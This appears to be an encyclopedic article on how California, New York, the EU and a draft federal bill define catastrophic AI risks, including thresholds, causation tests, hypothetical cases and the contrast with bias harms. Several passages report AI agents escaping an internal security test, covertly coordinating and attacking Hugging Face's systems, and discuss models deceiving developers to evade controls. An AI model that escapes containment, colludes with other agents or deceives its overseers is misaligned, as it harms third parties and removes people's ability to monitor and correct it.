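# Catastrophic risk categories in national AI policy: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of oversight and authoritarian control

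## What it means for a national AI policy to name a catastrophic risk

Some governments write separate rules for a few dangers from artificial intelligence, apart from their rules on everyday harms such as an unfair hiring decision or a wrongful refusal of credit. They call these dangers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large and sudden harm, such as many deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Most fall into four categories. The first is the use of an AI model to help build or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The second is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the power, water, hospital, financial and communications systems whose failure would endanger a society. The third is loss of oversight, which many official texts call loss of control, where people can no longer monitor, correct or stop an AI system. The fourth is authoritarian control,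 the use of AI by a government, company or small group to seize power, or to hold it beyond the reach of law, elections or resistance.

The categories differ most in who or what causes the harm. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks*, advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats humans, human–AI systems or AI systems as the relevant actor. Help with weapons is misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses the model as a tool. When people lose oversight, the system's own behaviour causes the harm, even if nobody intended it. Authoritarian control comes from whoever already commands the model, so it needs a different remedy. A developer can deny access to a would-be poisoner, but restricting access offers little protection against the people who control it.

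Cyberattacks fit this sorting badly because they are often misuse, but not always. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents, which carry out long tasks unaided, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They did so from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents that had communicated with each other beforehand. A policy that names cyberattacks only as something criminals do with a model would not cover a case like this.

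### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes "catastrophic" from "existential," terms that public debate often treats as synonyms. It ranks crises by how well a state can respond. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

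Drexel and Withers distinguished catastrophic risks from existential ones because they thought catastrophic risks were being overlooked amid two more prominent arguments, one about bias and discrimination in the present and the other about human extinction in the future. They argued that catastrophic risks were less speculative than existential ones and were often variants of things the US government already worried about, such as biological attacks, nuclear escalation and financial meltdowns.

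One part of the primer is out of date. In 2024 it said that deep-learning systems did not, in any obvious way, significantly alter the existing catastrophic risks in any one domain. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

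The scale ranks outcomes, and a single risk category can include outcomes across much of it. Loss of oversight might mean one runaway agent that does serious harm for a week before engineers shut it down, or it might mean the permanent end of human control. A law that defines catastrophe by a minimum amount of harm would also cover an existential event, so legislators can act on the category without first settling whether extinction is plausible.

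### Which models a policy covers

These policies mostly concern frontier models: general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Because these models are general-purpose, a single one can raise many unrelated dangers. The Federation of American Scientists listed what leading systems could do as of May 2026, including searching and synthesizing large bodies of text, writing and debugging software, analysing scientific material and helping users plan multi-step operations. The skill that helps a researcher with a biological dataset may also make a harmful experiment easier, and attackers can use a model to find software flaws just as defenders can. Older safety law usually regulates a product, such as a drug or an aircraft, for its use. A frontier model has no single use to regulate, so legislators have looked for another way to define which models they mean.

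California and New York both use computation to decide which developers their laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as those that also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

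Computation has merits as a test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider can roughly check it, and nobody has to agree on what counts as intelligence. For years it also tracked capability fairly well, because developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more data.

That link has weakened considerably. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in capability now came from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training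 run above 10^26 operations, which would put some of the world's strongest models below the threshold in both state laws.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Counting that stage would therefore not push the models back over the threshold. A reply in the same thread pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models have crossed it. One qualifying model is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, so Anthropic may well remain covered because of its largest model. The gap in coverage is larger for a developer with no model above the threshold, and for any duty that applies model by model.

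When the law was new, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more and more developers would cross a fixed threshold as computing improved and investment grew. The statute requires a regular review that could address either problem. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions still fit the frontier. But the department can only recommend changes. As Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) points out, the Legislature has to adopt them, and a legislature is slow compared with an industry that releases new models every few months.

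Several replacements have been proposed, and each has problems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would raise costs for smaller firms and that the threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut his comparison with leading models, at least for its own models. His objection about costs depends on whether the lower threshold comes with a revenue test, which would largely protect small firms.

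A law can also use spending instead of computation to decide which developers it covers. A Michigan bill, described in the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model. Annual spending may remain a suitable measure for longer than the computation used in one training run. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but developers now use much of it for experiments and for producing training data, outside the run that a law like California's measures.

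Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss as a basis for voluntary limits on development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan objects that it doesn't measure what later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), yet it scored 137 to o3's 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

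The most direct approach is to define covered models by what they can do. A ballot measure filed with the California Attorney General proposed this, with a commission to decide when a system's abilities pose a material risk of harm in named categories. This is the most sensible test in principle, but it is circular, because someone has to test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether the law requiring such tests applies to it. Requiring a capability test for every model above a low computation threshold would avoid this problem, but some harmless models would be tested too.

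### The instruments and their legal force

A government can name a catastrophic risk in documents whose legal force varies widely. A national strategy announces priorities and can steer budgets and ministries, but companies are not legally required to follow it. An executive order binds the agencies under the president or governor who signs it, but it can bind companies only where an existing statute gives it that power. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

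A statute binds companies directly and lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models, so any account of American policy relies heavily on state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois.

A code of practice falls in between. Developers choose whether to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. Voluntary accords have the least force. The declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 affirmed that AI could do catastrophic harm but set no penalties. Voluntary arrangements can also be secret. In August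 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check which dangers it names.

A panel of specialists doubted that more legal force always brings more safety. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts in three rounds about 11 kinds of measure. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as most promising. They rated mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors as least promising. The panel was small and judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a low score may partly reflect pessimism about Congress. It also met in January and February 2025, before any of the three state laws and well before AI agents began breaking into other companies'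 systems.

### From a named category to a duty

When a binding law names a category of risk, developers know what to look for and agencies know what to expect. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model it releases. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, developers must report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The Attorney General enforces these requirements.

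A hypothetical company, Larkfield, earns $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, so it counts as a large frontier developer. Because the law names help with CBRN weapons as a catastrophic risk, Larkfield's framework must address it. Larkfield commits in advance not to release a model that raises novices' success at a simulated weapons task by more than 20 percentage points.

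Larkfield tests the model using a design described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift. Of 60 volunteers with only ordinary tools, 6 succeed. Of 60 who also have the model, 24 succeed. The success rate rises from 10% to 40%, an uplift of 30 points, which is above the threshold. Larkfield holds the release, adds filters that block weapons questions, and repeats the test with fresh volunteers. This time 9 of the 60 with the model succeed, an uplift of 5 points. The company releases the filtered model and publishes its report. Its own scientists keep using the unfiltered version, so Larkfield also sends the state an assessment of the risk from that use. If someone later defeats the filters and uses the model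 in a deadly attack, the deadline for reporting it starts to run.

Larkfield chose nearly every number that mattered. If it had set its limit at 35 points, the first result would have triggered nothing, and the state would have had no ground for complaint, because the law sets no standard of its own and requires only that the company publish a limit and keep to it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of Larkfield's annual revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

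Ziosi and colleagues defend this light-touch approach on the grounds that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. A disclosure law makes companies, which hold most of the expertise, produce the evidence for better rules later, and it gives the government the means to check what they report. The argument is reasonable as long as no catastrophe occurs before that evidence is available.

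California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to halt the release of an AI model. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that would change this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a narrower proposal from Massachusetts senators, which would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

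*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add a category for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. California's recommendations would let the state cap that kind of development. Neither is law yet, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January 2027 to put California's recommendations into effect.

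## How laws decide that a harm is catastrophic

Legislators who list cyberattacks or weapons as dangers still have to separate a catastrophe from a smaller crime of the same kind. California's SB 53 does this by defining catastrophic risk, and most of the law's duties depend on that definition. A developer's published framework only has to address risks that meet it. The definition also limits whistleblower protection. Safety staff who report a public danger are protected only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, though they are also protected if they report any breach of the law itself.

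### California's definition, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws, gives the full wording. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a developer does with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

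- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risk, so a model can meet it before anyone gets hurt. But the statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or set a minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths. A second model is almost certain to contribute to an attack that kills 40. The first may pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, if a court accepts that 1 in 1,000 is material, but the second can't, even though its expected death toll is about four times as high.

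A developer can contribute to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage matters because thieves might copy a model from the company's servers, and use matters because a company may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation, because the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. California had considered a stricter test in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, an early version covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Applying that test means comparing the attack with what the attacker could have done without such a model, which is close to measuring uplift. If an attacker needed 22 months with the model and would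 have needed 24 without it, the model may have contributed materially, but it would be hard to argue that the attack would have been significantly more difficult without it.

The severity threshold can be met in two ways, through casualties or through $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 3 deaths and 48 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't meet the threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, which probably includes destroyed data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The $1 billion figure isn't adjusted for inflation, so the threshold will slowly become easier to reach. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money.

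The statute leaves "single incident" undefined too, and a good deal depends on it, as the test cases below show.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first covers information from a model that is already publicly available, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military cyber operation. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm.

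### A number and a listed act

To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a harm has to pass the severity threshold and also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. Suppose a frontier model recommends wrong drug doses because of one faulty update, doctors at several hospitals follow the advice, and 80 patients die. That is enough deaths to pass the threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon, escape anyone's control or commit a listed crime without supervision, so SB 53 doesn't treat the deaths as a catastrophe. They would fall under medical-safety and negligence law instead.

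The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts how OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. California's list includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control. But nobody has reported anything like 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so the harm was not catastrophic in the legal sense.

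It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report such an attack under SB 53. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", some of which are far less severe than a catastrophe. Loss of control counts if it causes a single death or bodily injury. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke it, and thereby showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could dispute each of those conditions after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The institute notes recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the European Commission's AI Office.

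Published summaries often omit or misstate part of the definition. A July 2025 committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025) described the bill's catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the threshold at the time. This omits the listed conduct and would wrongly include the hospital deaths. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* joins the casualty and dollar figures with "and", though either is enough. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* puts New York's threshold at 100 million people seriously hurt, but the legislature set it at 100 people. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, correctly includes the threshold, the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct.

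### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047 would have been a stronger law with a vaguer threshold. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". For CBRN weapons, critical harm meant mass casualties, which the bill did not define, and property damage alone did not qualify. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, it meant either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation. The bill also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", so a court could have applied it to an unlisted catastrophe.

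After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their report. The California Legislature's analysis calls the new bill much narrower than the vetoed one and its approach "very light-touch".

New York made a similar change within a single law. The version of the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) that the legislature first passed defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Like SB 1047, the act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

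Its test of causation was demanding. If a human attacker caused the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it. The attack also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer had to have had a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. The word "probable" could have excluded much of the misuse the law was meant to cover, because most developers could argue that a chemical attack is a possible but not probable consequence of releasing a general-purpose model.

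Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed and replaced the original article. The new text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the three exclusions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York kept its reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's 15 days, but dropped the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

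### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's main test for blocking a model's release or use. The government would need to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

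Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the company took the threshold directly from California law. The numbers match, but other parts of the test differ. The draft reportedly lists only biological weapons, while California's law also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The draft may cover more cyberattacks, because its reported wording doesn't require the model to act without human oversight. Quartz (2026) reported that the underlying proposals, which Anthropic published in June, also included a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development. That danger isn't among the reported grounds for blocking a model, though the draft deals with it elsewhere.

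The largest difference is that "imminent" replaces "material". If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and its filters were easy to defeat, the danger would be foreseeable and serious from the day of release. But a judge might well decide that the danger isn't imminent if nobody is yet known to be making the attempt. Cimino described Anthropic's aim as blocking a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That is a sensible test of a model's properties, but a model can have those properties long before any attack is close.

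The procedure makes it even harder to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available.

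The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A model that seemed likely to kill 40 people would fall below the federal threshold, and states could no longer suspend it on those grounds. Cimino replied that the threshold would not remove companies' liability or the government's other powers, such as export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic will rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

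### Four test cases

The four cases below are hypothetical. In each one, somebody has already established that a frontier model made a material contribution.

1. An AI agent acting alone attacks the control systems of several water companies in one night and destroys $700 million of equipment. Nobody is seriously hurt.
2. A model gives a poisoner expert help with a nerve agent, and its release kills 80 people.
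3. An agent acting alone steals $1 million from each of 2,000 businesses over a year, $2 billion in all.
4. An agent acting alone cuts off a city's electricity for four days. Businesses lose $4 billion in output, but burnt-out equipment and spoiled goods come to only $150 million.

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
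| $700 million attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| 80 deaths from a nerve agent | Probably | Only with 20 more serious injuries | Yes | No |
| 2,000 thefts of $1 million | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Blackout, mostly lost output | Probably | Arguable | Probably not | Unclear |

Only SB 1047 would have covered the $700 million attack, because its threshold was half as high as the others. A few years of ordinary inflation adjustments would not have changed this.

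The nerve agent attack, which killed 80 people, has 29 more victims than California's threshold requires. New York's original act would have required 20 more, but it also counted serious injuries, and an attack that killed 80 people would almost certainly seriously injure at least 20 others. Even then, the developer could have argued that the attack was not a probable consequence of releasing its model. SB 1047 would have left a court to decide whether 80 deaths are mass casualties, and most courts would probably agree that they are. Anthropic's draft does not cover this kind of weapon. If the attacker had used a pathogen, the government could have sought a blocking order if it foresaw the attack, but a judge would have had to agree that the danger was imminent.

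Whether the thefts qualify as catastrophic under California's law depends on how a court counts incidents. Theft is on the state's list and the total is twice the threshold, but each theft is only a thousandth of the threshold. The state would have a good argument that the thefts were a single incident if the agent had emptied all 2,000 accounts in an hour through one flaw in a payment system, but a poor one if the thefts were spread over a year and used varying methods. The original RAISE Act had no single-incident rule, and SB 1047 referred expressly to a "series of cyberattacks". Politico's account of Anthropic's draft doesn't mention a single-incident rule, but Cimino's remark that the threshold came from California law suggests that the company may have intended one.

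Whether the blackout counts as catastrophic in California depends largely on the word "property". The $4 billion of lost output harms the city, but sales that shops never made are not ordinarily property, even intangible property. That leaves $150 million, or 15% of California's threshold. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage" from attacks on critical infrastructure, a term that more naturally includes lost output. New York's "rights in money or property" could cover some of the lost output, such as payments due under contracts. Four days without power might well cause more than 50 deaths and serious injuries in the city, for example from failed medical equipment or road accidents, and California would then count the blackout because of its casualties.

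### Whether a body count is callous or arbitrary

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's draft objected to the threshold itself, saying the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, answers that a threshold for one government power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. That is legally correct, because SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place. A developer whose model helped to kill 40 people could still face lawsuits under the usual rules. Neely adds a better objection, that the company subject to the threshold wrote its first version.

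The figures look arbitrary. California lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50 between July and September 2025, and New York followed six months later. The legislative findings in SB 53 give no reason for either number. Dividing the damage threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty in California, against $10 million in New York's original act, but nothing in the texts suggests that legislators were pricing lives. The numbers more likely came from bargaining. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, guesses that its drafters set them as low as they thought they could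 get away with.

Any fixed threshold separates some nearly identical disasters, and legislators accept this in many other laws because companies need to know in advance where the line is. Under SB 53, a developer with a model that might kill 45 people can leave that risk out of its framework, but a careful developer would probably address it anyway, because the same weakness might kill 60. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not seek a blocking order in the same case. An imperfect threshold is therefore much more harmful in a law about stopping models than in a law about publishing documents. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

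### Harm that accumulates

The 2,000 thefts illustrate a common objection to single-incident rules. An AI system can repeat a modest crime thousands of times at almost no cost, and the victims lose as much as they would in one large attack. A criminal group, or an agent that had escaped control, could do enormous damage without causing any incident that counts as catastrophic under California law.

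Supporters of the rule can reply that almost any popular product would look catastrophic if legislators added up enough small harms. If a model had a billion users and one in 10 million suffered a serious injury connected with it, the total would be 100 people. Adding up harms this way would turn a law meant for sudden disasters into a general consumer safety law, which needs different expertise and remedies.

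This reply is weaker because the threshold isn't the only test. The list of conduct already excludes most everyday harms, since a user who follows bad medical advice isn't the victim of an unsupervised cyberattack or a theft. The single-incident rule therefore mainly excludes repeated serious crime by AI systems, and there is little reason to exclude that. A legislature could fix this by treating acts as one incident when the same model commits them by the same method or as part of one campaign. SB 1047's reference to a series of cyberattacks was a step in that direction.

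### Preventing a disaster with a test for disasters

A third objection is that nobody can count the dead until an attack has happened, so a threshold set in deaths and dollars comes too late to prevent the attack. Anthropic seems to have once favoured waiting for actual harm. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses a July 2024 letter that Axios attributed to the company. The letter urged California to focus SB 1047 on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". By June 2026 the company was asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models before release.

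For SB 53 the objection is only partly right, because developers apply the numbers to a forecast when they assess a new model. They translate the legal threshold into something they can measure, as Larkfield did with its limit on uplift. This translation is the weak point, because no experiment shows that a 20-point rise in novices' success, but not a 19-point rise, would push casualties above 50, and the state has little means of checking a company's judgement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

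The objection is stronger against Anthropic's draft. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but the department would then need to win in court before anyone had to withdraw the model. Mowshowitz argues that the government should take the model down first and the company should challenge the decision afterwards. Cimino compared the draft's procedure with the law on urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz answers that even under that law a court can issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. Mistakes with frontier AI may also be impossible to undo, which is a good reason to accept some wrongful interruptions. But a government could easily abuse this power by threatening a company that had displeased it, so a quick hearing after the order would be an essential safeguard.

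### Estimating the cost in advance

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the cost of such disasters before they happen. For years the US government has required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, as part of a federal programme that shares terrorism losses with the industry. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

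To apply this exercise to the blackout above, officials might specify which city loses power, for how many days, and which equipment the attack destroys. Each insurer would go through its own policies and report what it would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business, injuries and deaths. The reports might add up to $120 million for property and $2.5 billion for interrupted business. Legislators would then know, before any attack, that a threshold based on property damage would exclude a disaster costing well over $2 billion, and they could change the wording.

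The exercise would also give developers and regulators a shared set of scenarios, so a company could no longer choose the ones in which its model looked harmless. It would make the $1 billion figure easier to defend or replace, because legislators could compare it with the estimated cost of specific attacks.

Insurers' estimates would still leave out many losses because they include only what is insured. Losses to an uninsured household or a public hospital might not be counted at all. A scenario also estimates how severe an attack would be but not how likely it is, and SB 53 requires a judgement about both. Terrorism is easier to model in one respect, because engineers know roughly what a bomb of a given size does to a building. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI agent operating out of control in a power grid, and a permanent loss of control may leave no insurance claims to add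 up. Carpenter's method therefore suits cyberattacks best. It could also help with some weapons scenarios, especially if officials counted casualties separately from insured losses.

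## How catastrophic risks are separated from bias and unfairness

California's threshold and its list of conduct exclude most of the harm that AI systems have already done. Much of that harm is bias and unfairness, where AI decisions wrongly disadvantage people or groups, for example in hiring, credit, policing or welfare. Governments that separate it from catastrophic risk rely on some mixture of five differences: it builds up gradually rather than suddenly; it reaches people one decision at a time; it has already been observed, while most catastrophes are forecasts; it depends more on how an organisation uses a model than on the model itself; and discrimination law already provides remedies for it. Two welfare scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, show how far each difference holds.

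### The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model gave higher risk scores to claimants without Dutch nationality. Staff often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and some lost their homes or jobs. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

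Australia's scheme, which the public called Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. It took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. The system counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and calculated that they had claimed too much. They then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

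Robodebt fails California's catastrophe test at almost every step. It used no frontier model. Officials raised the debts over four years, so there was no single incident, and wrongful debt collection isn't on the list of conduct. They claimed more than US$1 billion but collected less than US$600 million, and a false debt isn't obviously damage to property. Families told a royal commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, but nobody has established how many deaths the scheme caused. The Dutch scandal fails the test for similar reasons. Both would probably still fail if the governments had used a frontier model.

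This exclusion makes sense in a law about frontier developers, because no developer could have prevented Robodebt by testing a model more carefully. But it is a poor guide to how serious the harm was, since the scheme made false claims against roughly one in 60 people in Australia.

### Speed and the number of victims

The European Union's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in December 2024, explains its choice of risks in unusual detail. It looks for harm that happens fast, sets off chain reactions, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people affect a great many. But its core list also includes "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which is rarely fast and seldom the work of a few people, so a risk evidently did not have to be sudden to be included.

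Speed matters mainly because it determines whether anyone can stop the harm once it has started. Complaints had made the flaw in Robodebt public by January 2017, so the government had time to limit the damage, but it kept the scheme going until November 2019. After someone releases a contagious pathogen, there may be no time to limit the damage. This is a good reason to regulate sudden harms before they happen, and to rely more on appeals, audits and complaints for gradual ones. Robodebt also shows that those methods fail if officials ignore the results.

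The number of victims is a much weaker way to separate catastrophic risks from bias and unfairness. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the people who apply to one employer, and the next employer's recruiter may have different prejudices. But if 500 employers screen applicants with the same model, someone whom the model underrates may be rejected by all 500. Each victim experiences a single decision, and courts usually judge decisions one at a time, but an organisation has repeated the same error many times. Robodebt's formula affected far more people than most of the attacks that catastrophe laws describe.

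### Observed and forecast harm

Critics of catastrophe lists often point out that bias is documented while catastrophes are mostly hypothetical. In comments on the first draft of the European code, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said there was evidence of serious and perhaps intractable bias in current general-purpose models (CDT, 2024). It thought the drafters had put too much emphasis on the possible scale of theoretical dangers, and asked them to weigh probability and severity explicitly.

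That request is reasonable but difficult to carry out. It would require comparing, say, 20,000 wrongful job rejections a year with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. That chance amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, but there is no agreement on how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death.

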